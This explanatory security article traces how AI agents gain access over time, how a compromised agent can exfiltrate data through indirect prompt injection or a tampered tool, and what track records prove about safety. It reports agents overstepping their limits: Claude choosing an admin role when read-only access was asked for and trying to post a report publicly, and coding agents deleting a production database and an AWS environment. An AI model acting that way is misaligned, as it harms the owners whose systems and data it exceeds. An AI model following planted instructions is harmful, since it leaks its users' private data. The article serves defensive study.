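# Compromised AI agents: how access accumulates and how data leaves unnoticed

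## What the pattern is and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act. It can, for example, read files, run code or send messages, whereas a plain chatbot can only reply. The research firm Gartner estimated that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025, according to SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year* (2026). An agent's usefulness depends on what it can access, so its owners tend to give it more access over time, such as another mailbox or permission to send messages. An outsider who gains control of the agent can use all of that access to gather data and send it out, and the agent may have had permission for every step.

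### How an agent acts

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. To do something like open a mailbox, the model needs a tool call. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each ("search the calendar", "send an email"). When a tool fits the task, the model writes a short structured request with the tool's name and the details needed. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces either another request or an answer. An agent repeats this loop as often as the job needs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written jointly with the cyber agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also lists memory and planning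 among the usual parts of an agent. The agencies stress that agents pursue loosely specified goals without a person watching continuously.

*Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue* (Palo Alto Networks, 2025) compares tools to limbs attached to a brain. The comparison fairly describes what tools add, but it leaves out that the model's request does nothing until another program acts on it, and that program can reject the request.

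If the system running an agent checks anything, it checks permissions, which are recorded grants that let the agent use a tool or read a data source. Some systems also show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Many let the user switch to auto-approve, so that actions go ahead without anyone approving each one.

Mail, files and customer records often sit on services that other companies run. An agent usually gets into them with an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one service act in a user's account on another without the password. (OAuth is the standard behind the familiar screen that asks whether an app may access your account.) A token can carry limits, called scopes, such as "read the calendar and nothing else", but developers don't always set them. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* describes a finance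 executive who delegates a task to an agent that only needs to look up that day's meetings. The easy option is to give the agent the executive's own token, which also lets it read every email, change the calendar and open every document in the executive's drive. Auth0 sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but there is no dispute that a token grants the same access whatever the task.

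The finance example breaks the rule of least privilege, under which a program or person gets only the access that the present task needs. Access grows beyond that through privilege creep, the build-up of permissions that people add as needs arise and seldom withdraw. An agent's reach is everything it can read, change or send by combining its permissions, so no single permission shows the full extent of it. Obsidian Security, another vendor, observes that different people add connections to an agent at different times for different tasks, that nobody re-evaluates the total, and that few would have approved it as one request.

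### An office assistant in five steps

An invented example makes this easier to follow. A firm sets up an assistant for its staff, and over a year or so the assistant grows:

1. It answers questions from the staff handbook, such as how many days of leave carry over.
2. It also reads one employee's mailbox and calendar, so that it can tell her what needs a reply before Thursday.
3. It may send mail, because she is tired of copying out its drafts.
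4. It also reads a shared drive and the customer records, since half of her mail is about customers.
5. It may make web requests, which lets it look up a supplier's address or the status of a delivery.

Nobody at the firm has done anything foolish, but the steps differ in kind. While the assistant has only the handbook, it reads only the firm's own material and the questions that staff type in. Access to the mailbox changes this because anyone can write to it. Permission to send mail gives the assistant its first outlet, meaning a channel by which an agent can pass data beyond its owner's control. Web requests are a less obvious outlet, because requesting a page also sends information to whoever runs the site. The shared drive and customer records add no outlets, but they add a great deal of data that could leave through an existing one, so the number of possible routes grows faster than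 the list of grants.

### The four stages

The general pattern starts with a narrow first use, like the handbook. People then give the agent more access, often because of its track record, which is its history of past work. The next stage is compromise, when the agent, or the access given to it, serves someone other than its user or operator. An attacker might steal a token, tamper with a tool, or use indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker then uses the agent or its access to quietly collect data and send it out. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data to someone who should not have it, and dwell time is the time between the start of a compromise and its discovery.

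The closest thing to a full published account is a scenario in the guide from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. A malicious actor then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because the actions run under a trusted identity.

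The scenario matches the pattern closely but not fully. The agent has broad access from the first day, and it is other agents' trust in it that grows. The damage is fraud rather than data theft, although the agencies warn elsewhere in the guide that an attacker could use a compromised agent's legitimate access to exfiltrate data while the agent appears to work normally. The scenario is also an illustration, not a case report.

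Other accounts cover parts of the chain. Palo Alto Networks describes the early part, in which agents start with little access and careful oversight, administrators tire of reviewing requests, and agents accumulate broad privileges that nobody reviews again. Rasmussen (2026), in *AI agents are the new insider threat*, published by the identity vendor Okta (which owns Auth0), reports a similar complaint from Mrityunjay Gautam, the security chief of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Gautam says users who face repeated prompts stop reading them and eventually tell the agent to stop asking. For the later part, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a compromised agent that works under valid credentials, persists for long periods and takes data in ways that look legitimate, though its source for that passage is a trade publication, Tech Monitor. Much of this description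 therefore comes from companies that sell a remedy. That doesn't make it wrong, and government agencies give much the same account, but it is a reason to look for measurements before accepting any claim about how common the pattern is.

Records of real incidents also tend to cover only some of the stages. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP (2025), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, has separate entries for hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, and abusing its identity and privileges, and it pairs entries with different incidents. As of early December 2026, no public record of a single incident appears to cover all four stages, so the whole chain is partly inferred from its parts.

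Some steps in that inference are stronger than others. We hardly need evidence that added access makes a compromise worse, since whoever controls an agent controls what it can reach that day. Data can then leave unnoticed at some organisations but not others, depending on their monitoring. We can't tell from the individual steps how often the whole sequence happens.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which an agent's access and autonomy increase step by step. From outside, this looks just like the first half of the pattern, but the agencies want continuous evaluation to decide each expansion and want access rolled back after failures. They would also confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, which would have kept the office assistant from reaching the customer records.

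### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for the central problem long before language models. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing information was lost.

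Hardy explained that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and it could not state which it was using for a given write. Hardy also asked when the program had gone wrong, since the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. The answer was that it became wrong when the staff added the licence, although nobody had changed the code that wrote the output. The same can happen to the office assistant. Its model may be identical at the handbook stage and the web-request stage, but its authority has changed, so a test at the first stage would provide very little information about the assistant at the second.

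Hardy's remedy for compilers was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user passes the compiler a capability for the user's own output file, the compiler writes to that file, and a file name alone no longer gives access.

Language models are a harder case. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that they are "inherently confusable". A database can keep commands and data apart because it processes them differently, but a model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to favour the user's instructions, or mark the outside text as data. David C grants that such measures make attacks harder, but the model still has no built-in distinction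 between instructions and data, so some risk will probably always remain. Capabilities would still help by limiting what an agent can do, but the model usually chooses which one to use next, and an attacker can confuse it into choosing badly.

Better identity checks don't solve the problem either. An opinion piece in SC Media points out that tools validate an agent's credentials, not the intent of the person behind it. A confused deputy therefore passes these checks, because its credentials are valid.

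### How far an agent resembles an insider

Security writers often describe a compromised agent as an insider threat, and the comparison partly fits because neither an insider nor an agent needs to break in. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so the term covers careless and deceived people as well as thieves. An agent that follows planted instructions is most like an employee who is tricked into opening a malicious attachment.

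By that definition, though, an insider is a person. CISA revised its insider-threat guide on 9 September 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*) but did not extend it to agents. The new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees (SecureWorld, *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, 2026). Security executives at SailPoint and BeyondTrust, which both sell identity products, told SecureWorld that the risk now extends to AI agents inside the organisation.

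The dispute over the word matters less than which defences carry over. Programmes aimed at human insiders watch for signs of motive, such as a grievance, a missed promotion or a bitter resignation. A post on the site of the professional association ISACA, sponsored by the training company QA, points out that an agent needs no motive, so there is no grievance to spot. The post adds that people keep fairly predictable hours and can explain themselves when questioned, while agents run around the clock. An agent will also produce an explanation on request, but a compromised agent's explanation is unreliable. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* makes the related point that a human thief has limited attention.

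Having one agent check another is also less useful than having one employee check another. Agents trained on similar data may well fall for the same trick in the same way, which two employees seldom do. For this reason, *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) advises against relying on one agent to review another as a main safeguard. Some of these researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services.

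The comparison with employees makes agents look worse than they are in one respect. Employees would not tolerate losing their access after every task and getting only a small part of it back for the next, but an agent can be designed to work this way. Gekker and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which the agent gets a short-lived identity for each task, with permissions for that task alone, instead of the user's full set. The office assistant, by contrast, has one standing identity, and at its fifth step every permission it has been granted since the handbook is still active.

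## Access: how an assistant's reach grows with each grant

At its fifth step, the office assistant holds seven permissions, and a reviewer would find a sensible reason for each. The assistant can email the customer records to a stranger because one permission lets it read the records and another lets it email any address. No single permission allows this.

### Permission and reach

Computer scientists drew this distinction well before language models. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, separates permission from authority, the older name for reach. Permission is what a program may do to the things it can access directly, while authority also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a computer's password file and Bob may not, but Alice may send messages to Bob. If she sends him copies of the file,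 Bob can read it too, although every record of his permissions shows that he can't.

Bob's reach therefore depends on what Alice does, which nobody can fully predict. Miller and Shapiro note that the arrangement of permissions still allows a cautious estimate of whether Bob can reach the file. The answer is a reliable "no" if nothing connects the file to him, and otherwise a "maybe". That "maybe" is harder to dismiss with agents. In ordinary software a programmer decides which component passes data to which, but in an agent the model's output determines this during the job, and the result may differ next time.

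Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, describe three tools that are each harmless alone. The first reads a secret key and stores it in memory that all the tools share. The second writes the shared memory to a log file, and the third uploads the log to a remote debugging service, so the key reaches a company that never needed it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the general case semantic privilege escalation, in which a series of individually authorised tool calls has a combined effect that exceeds what anyone meant to authorise. A system that checks calls one at a time can't detect this kind of escalation.

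ACaM is a program that traces such chains through an agent's source code. Across 43 real agents, it found 123 paths that could run unintended code or expose credentials, and the researchers confirmed by hand that each one existed. They built working exploits for only ten of the serious findings, so a path in the code is still a "maybe" in Miller and Shapiro's sense.

A permission list can also be wrong about what a single tool does. Santra and colleagues cite earlier work on tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, that found a mismatch between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases. The model picks tools by their descriptions and never sees the code. Some access never appears on the list. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents inherit credentials and network access from the environment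 they run in. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that can't open a sensitive file but can approve someone else's access to it.

### Counting the paths out

Suppose an agent can read *s* sources and has *k* outlets. Data from any source can leave by any outlet, so there are *s* × *k* paths out. For the office assistant this gives:

| Step | New grant | Permissions held | Sources (*s*) | Outlets (*k*) | Paths (*s* × *k*) |
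|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the handbook | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Read the mailbox and calendar | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Send mail | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Read the shared drive and customer records | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | Make web requests | 7 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

A new source adds *k* paths and a new outlet adds *s*, so the risk a grant adds depends on what the assistant already has. Web requests would have added one path at the handbook stage but add five at step 5. Someone who approves them so that the assistant can check on a delivery has little reason to think about the customer records.

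The count stays at zero until step 3. That zero reliably means data can't get out, as long as the list of outlets is complete and the attacker has to work through the assistant. An attacker who steals the assistant's OAuth token can bypass the assistant and read the mailbox directly at step 2, even though the assistant has no outlet yet.

The count also treats the handbook and the customer records as equals, although a leak of the handbook's leave policy would do little harm. It leaves out what an outsider could learn by combining sources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that combines calendar, location, email and contacts to infer relationships that no single tool disclosed. Five sources can form 31 combinations of one or more, and any of them could go into one email. The ten paths at step 5 are therefore a count of routes and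 a poor guide to how much data could leave through them.

### The lethal trifecta

The path count also ignores how an attacker would get control. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, supplies that part. Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warned against any agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have written
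- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

Because a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's, an attacker who gets text in front of the agent may be able to make it fetch private data and send it out. This attack fails if the agent can't access private data, can't read text from the attacker, or can't send data out.

Step 2 gives the office assistant two of the three, since a mailbox is private and anyone can write to it. Step 3 adds the third, an outlet. Which grant completes the set depends on the order. If the firm had allowed web requests at the handbook stage, the assistant would already have had an outlet and a supply of untrusted pages, but little worth stealing. Permission to read the mailbox would then have been the dangerous grant, though it would have looked like the mildest one on the list.

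Willison counts even loading an image from the web or offering the user a link to click as external communication, because either can carry data out. If the firm's chat window loads outside images, the assistant could already send data out at step 2, and the zero in the table was wrong.

A single tool can supply all three parts of the trifecta. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read public comments from strangers, read private code and publish changes. Such tools seem to be rare, though. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers, the packages that connect agents to services. They confirmed that 1,062 tools could take in outside content, read private data or send data out in a way an attacker could exploit. Of these, 1,043 could do only one of the three, 17 could do two, and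 2 could do all three. So the trifecta nearly always comes from a person combining tools. Willison likewise complains that vendors can repair their own products but can't protect users who mix tools from different places.

In 2025 he thought there was "a very good chance" that a model would obey a planted instruction, but that estimate is now dated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which made ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with an automatic safety check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with its own automatic review switched on and 19.03% with full access. The testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks aimed at the newer ones might do better. The trifecta is still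 a good guide to what a successful attack could take, but no longer to how often attacks succeed.

### How access accumulates

Access grows most visibly when someone installs a new connector. A connector usually brings several tools (those in Zhao and colleagues' collection had about nine each), so a person who installs it for one tool may also get the others.

Consent screens can have the same effect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) summarises a study of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, who found coarse permissions, missing or deceptive options for revoking them, and access broader than users had agreed to in the conversation. An "Allow All" grant of this kind played a part in the breach at the web-hosting company Vercel. Sometimes no one can see how broad a grant is. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent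 that used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed it to delete live data, and the agent erased the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds.

Often nobody chooses the agent's permissions, because it inherits the user's. Miller and Shapiro complained in 2003 that a game of Solitaire ran with all of its user's authority and could have read the user's email. The inheritance matters more when people hold far more access than they use. The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which the permissions vendor Oso produced with the data-security company Cyera, covers 2.4 million workers, who left 96% of their permissions unused over 90 days. People who never opened the application account for much of that figure, but even active users left 83% unused.

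Oso argues that agents will use permissions that people leave unused. Its study measured people, so it can't show this, but there is some evidence elsewhere. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. Agents can also request too much access on someone's behalf. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. An automatic check caught the mismatch.

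A "don't ask again" rule works differently. It adds no source and no outlet, but it removes the person from a path that already existed. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which works largely through a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. In June 2026, by Anthropic's count:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule, which lets commands of a given kind run without a prompt, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks
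- 62% had used bypass mode, which skips the prompts altogether, or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode

These numbers need careful interpretation because an allow-rule might cover only a project's tests or any Python code, which Anthropic regards as equivalent to allowing any command. The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" once, even about something trivial. The users are also mostly programmers, and Anthropic published the figures while arguing for a replacement. Still, shell commands can read files and contact the web, so a broad rule gives the agent both sources of data and outlets for it. Users loosen these settings partly because the agent has worked well for them so far.

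The replacement is auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) rather than a person checks each action. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. It suspends the broadest allow-rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches modes.

### Grants that nobody withdraws

Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Pincer*, blame privilege creep on permissions that users grant under a deadline and rarely revoke. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, offer a way to measure it. At each step *t* of a job they take the set of permissions the agent could use, *A*ₜ, remove the set that the step needs, *P*ₜ, and count what is left. The total over all steps is the exposure:

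exposure = Σₜ |*A*ₜ \ *P*ₜ|

Suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and then sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. Its exposure is the number of unneeded permissions it holds at each step, added up over the three steps. If it gets all three permissions at the start and keeps them, the exposure is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when first needed and then keeps it, the exposure is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission also expires at the end of its step, the exposure is zero.

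Only part of this is privilege creep, which Yu and colleagues define as access that persists after its last justified use. Creep accounts for three of the six in the first arrangement and all three in the second. Granting permissions one at a time, as they become necessary, halves the exposure in this example but does not reduce creep. The same pattern held across 12 longer jobs the researchers constructed. Average exposure was 26 with everything granted at the start and 13 with grants on demand, and creep accounted for 13 in both cases.

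They also ran one small live test, in which a model doing a simulated mail job sent the proper message and then encountered a planted request to send a second one. The second message went out in all nine runs where permissions lasted and in none of the three where they expired. The agent finished its required work in all 24 runs, including those without a planted request. This is encouraging for expiry, but the expiring version depended on knowing in advance exactly what each step would need. The office assistant's needs can't be predicted that way, because its user will want to send mail again tomorrow and nobody knows when it will last need the customer records.

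Someone therefore has to review old grants, but the tools for doing so are limited. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems, nearly all from research papers, that let users set permissions for their agents. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two others learned rules from a user's decisions and gave the user no way to reverse them.

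The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 did better on this point, with an odd exception. Once a user gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, they could not revoke it within the app. A new session started without the access, but reopening an old session restored it. The product may have changed since, but the case shows that closing a session does not necessarily revoke its permissions.

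Revoking an agent's access also can't take back what it has already read. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. They class this as overextension of delegated authority, in which permissions or decisions that a user delegated for one purpose gradually extend into broader activities. It is one of 12 kinds of failure in their taxonomy and appears in 44 of the 695 documented incidents they used to build it. The incidents come from public databases, so the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use.

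Another of their examples involves Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud business assigned it to fix a bug. By Wang and colleagues' account, Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for such changes. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

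Amazon disputes the press reports behind this account. It blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role, and says that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region and that any developer tool could have caused it. But according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also acknowledged that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The two sides disagree about how far to blame the AI, but they agree that somebody had too much access. Amazon's version may be the better illustration, since it suggests that nobody knew how much the role allowed. The case involved no attacker and no stolen data, so it shows only the access stage of the pattern. It also fits the category loosely, because the agent got the engineer's access all at once rather than gradually.

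### Which grants are worth having

There is a good case for broad access. An assistant that can't see customer records is little help with customer mail, and one that stops to ask about everything may save no time. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review, though early adopters may well be busier anyway. Rathee and colleagues argue that the strictest defences remove so much function that people won't adopt them. Michael and Roesner found that none of the 21 systems they examined fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

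Too little access can also cause problems. In another of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check also blocked that attempt. A working way to share the report internally would have been safer and more useful.

An assistant can also interrupt people less often without gaining wider access. Nobody needs a prompt each time it opens the handbook, and removing that prompt adds no path for data to leave. The same test applies to other grants. A grant adds no path if it adds neither a source nor an outlet, or if it adds a source while there are no outlets.

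Reading the mailbox at step 2 passes, at least against an attacker who has to work through the assistant. Sending mail at step 3 doesn't pass, but that access could be narrowed. The assistant could save drafts in the employee's mailbox for her to send, which would spare her most of the copying she was tired of. It could also send mail by itself to colleagues only, if the mail system enforces the limit and nothing forwards the messages outside.

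Once an assistant has an outlet, even read-only grants fail the test. For theft, the grant that matters is read access to the customer records, which adds a path for every outlet the assistant has. Oso advises firms to lock down the power to modify, delete and export first and to treat read-only access as a lower priority, which is sensible if the worry is damage to the records. Calendar access is also riskier than it looks, because an invitation to an outside address can carry text just as an email can.

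Web requests at step 5 can be narrower too. The assistant could check on a delivery with access to one courier's service instead of the whole web. That service is still an outlet, because the courier would receive whatever the assistant sent, but an attacker would gain nothing without access to the courier's systems.

With all of these substitutions, the assistant could still answer questions, sort the mail, look up customers, prepare replies and track parcels. It could not reply to a customer overnight while the staff were asleep. Some firms will want it to do that, but any set of grants that allows it also creates a path for data to leave, because the customer is outside the firm.

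## Trust: what a record of good work shows about safety

By the time the office assistant could send mail, it had sorted one employee's mailbox for months and drafted many of her replies. She would probably have said she trusted it, which could mean three different things. She might be confident that it does ordinary work well (competence), or that a stranger can't turn it against her with a hostile email (resistance). Or she might only mean that she had decided to give it access, which people can do without either kind of confidence, perhaps because a deadline is close.

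Months of good drafts are evidence that an assistant is competent, but they are evidence that it can resist attacks only if someone attacked it during those months and failed. The user can't easily find out whether anyone did. But she can see the assistant's competence, and people seem to grant access largely because of it.

### How trust grows with use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers the use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose gradually to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Anthropic takes the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily.

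Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between a user's instruction and the point where it stops. Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action beforehand. That is plausible, and it may work well for ordinary mistakes. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%). Suspected attacks are not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Stepping in is also little use against data theft, because a single tool call can send a file out before anyone reacts.

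Some of the growing confidence was justified. Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

The figures are limited to one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software work, where they can test the results. Trust may grow more slowly in law or medicine, where checking takes more effort. Claude Code at the time asked before each action by default, so part of the rise may come from users who always wanted fewer prompts and took a while to change the setting. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The 40% also describes unusually heavy users, who may have been keener on autonomy from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published had averaged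 about five a day.

Software practitioners report similar behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor. The survey item combined experience with reputation, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of a track record. More directly, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had worked reliably several times.

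Of the practitioners, 61.7% also said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information. Most would therefore have stopped the office assistant at step 2. But 98.1% were more comfortable with read-only permissions, even though an agent with read-only access can still collect data for a theft.

These are self-reports from volunteers the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. Salerno and colleagues caution against applying the results to all practitioners. They also warn that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so a system shouldn't treat those clicks as a lasting preference.

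The warning matters because researchers are already building systems that learn from past choices. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. They then built a model that predicted each person's choices from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. With no history of a person's choices, its accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four queries added 10.8 percentage points.

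People's permission choices are consistent enough for a model to predict, but a prediction counted as right if it matched the person's choice, and that choice was often wrong. The researchers had added unnecessary data to a quarter of the permission questions and had warned participants that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much. Even so, when participants mistook unnecessary data for necessary data, they shared it about 78% of the time. Only 3.0% of participants never shared more than a task required. A perfect predictor would reproduce all of this oversharing. The actual model would also have shared 15.2% of the items that participants had said never to share.

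Participants became more careful when the assistant made mistakes. The share who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6% when its requests included data it didn't need. That is a reasonable response to visible errors, but someone using the assistant to steal data tries to avoid them.

People also trust an agent more with some tasks than with others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five everyday tasks. On a five-point scale, average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 for four of the tasks and 3.10 for the fifth, emailing a professor. The students' wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. All 20 objected to OpenClaw sending the email without showing it to them, although most thought the email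 itself was adequate. One student had told the agent to send it and still expected it to pause first.

Higher stakes alone didn't lower trust. The task the researchers considered riskiest was checking which file to hand in as a final assignment, but students could verify the answer before acting on it, and their trust stayed at 3.80. Pochampally and colleagues think trust fell when an action couldn't be undone and another person would see it, though their design can't separate the effects of those two features. All the students also did the tasks in the same order with made-up documents, and they were partly reacting to one version of one product.

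The students' caution made sense for ordinary mistakes but would do less against theft. Searching a folder that included financial records received a trust score of 3.90 and little demand for approval, yet a search like that is how private data gets into an agent's working memory.

### The argument from a good record

The reasoning behind many grants could be written out like this:

1. The agent has worked well so far.
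2. Its future work will resemble its past work.
3. So it is safe to give it more access.

The first premise depends on how carefully people check the agent's work, because a session with an unnoticed leak is also recorded as a good one. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose promoting agents partly on how rarely people correct them, but they concede that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped looking carefully. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also warns that people tend to over-trust a system that has been reliable in the past, according to Computer Weekly.

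Suppose the record is accurate and shows no failures in *n* sessions. If the sessions are independent and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

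For a user with 50 clean sessions, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 6%, and for one with 750 it is 0.4%. Such a record is evidence of competence, but 0.4% is less comforting than it sounds, because an agent failing at that rate would fail about three times in the next 750 sessions.

The bound applies only to sessions like those already in the record. To learn about resistance, we have to count the attacks in the record instead of the sessions. If the agent has faced *m* attacks and resisted them all, the same calculation gives an upper bound on the chance that the next attack of that kind succeeds:

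| Attacks resisted (*m*) | 95% upper bound on an attack's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 750 | 0.4% |

With no attacks in the record, the formula becomes (1 − *p*)⁰, which equals 1 for any *p*. An agent that gives in to every attack would have produced the same 750 clean sessions as one that resists them all.

Deliberate testing can fill this gap. The 720 failed attempts on Claude models in the Trajectory Labs tests put an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate of such attacks, the same bound that 750 clean sessions give for ordinary use. However, the attempts weren't fully independent, and if we count only the 72 scenarios behind them, the bound is about 4%. Some of the attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. A programmer who had found both companies' products reliable at everyday coding could not have predicted this difference from that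 experience.

The best argument for track records is that some of those ordinary sessions probably contained attacks. An assistant that has read strangers' email for a year may have ignored planted instructions without anyone noticing. Its clean record would then be some evidence of resistance. But nobody knows *m*. If 1% of 750 sessions contained an attack, *m* is about 8 and the bound is still 31%. The attacks may also have been crude ones sent to thousands of mailboxes, and someone who specifically wants this firm's customer records would try harder.

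Another problem with the second premise is that granting more access changes the work. A year of answering questions from the handbook is little evidence of how the assistant handles a mailbox full of strangers' messages. Even if the permissions stay the same, the model can change, and so can a tool that behaved well for months.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, deals with this by asking separately whether a piece of evidence is valid and whether it applies to present conditions. A trading agent might pass every test in a calm market. If the market then collapses, the test results are still valid, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, even though the agent has not changed. Under Shajari's scheme, the agent's authority would shrink automatically, and a trade authorised before the change but still queued would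 need fresh authorisation. Shajari has tried the scheme only on simulated trading. A firm can use the distinction without the software, by accepting that its assistant's record is excellent and still asking whether the record covers what the assistant is about to do.

### What more access does to the expected loss

The conclusion that more access is safe also needs a premise about how much the firm stands to lose. For attacks, this can be written as:

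expected loss = (chance of an attack) × (chance it succeeds) × (what the agent can reach)

Suppose the office assistant has a 10% chance of being attacked in a given year, an attack has a 5% chance of success, and a successful attack exposes 20,000 customer records. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.05 × 20,000, or 100 records a year.

In practice, the firm would lose all 20,000 records in about one year out of 200 and none in the other years, so it would have about a 98% chance of going five years without a loss. With an assistant against which attacks succeeded ten times as often, the chance would still be about 77%. Five years without a loss therefore does little to show which of the two assistants a firm has.

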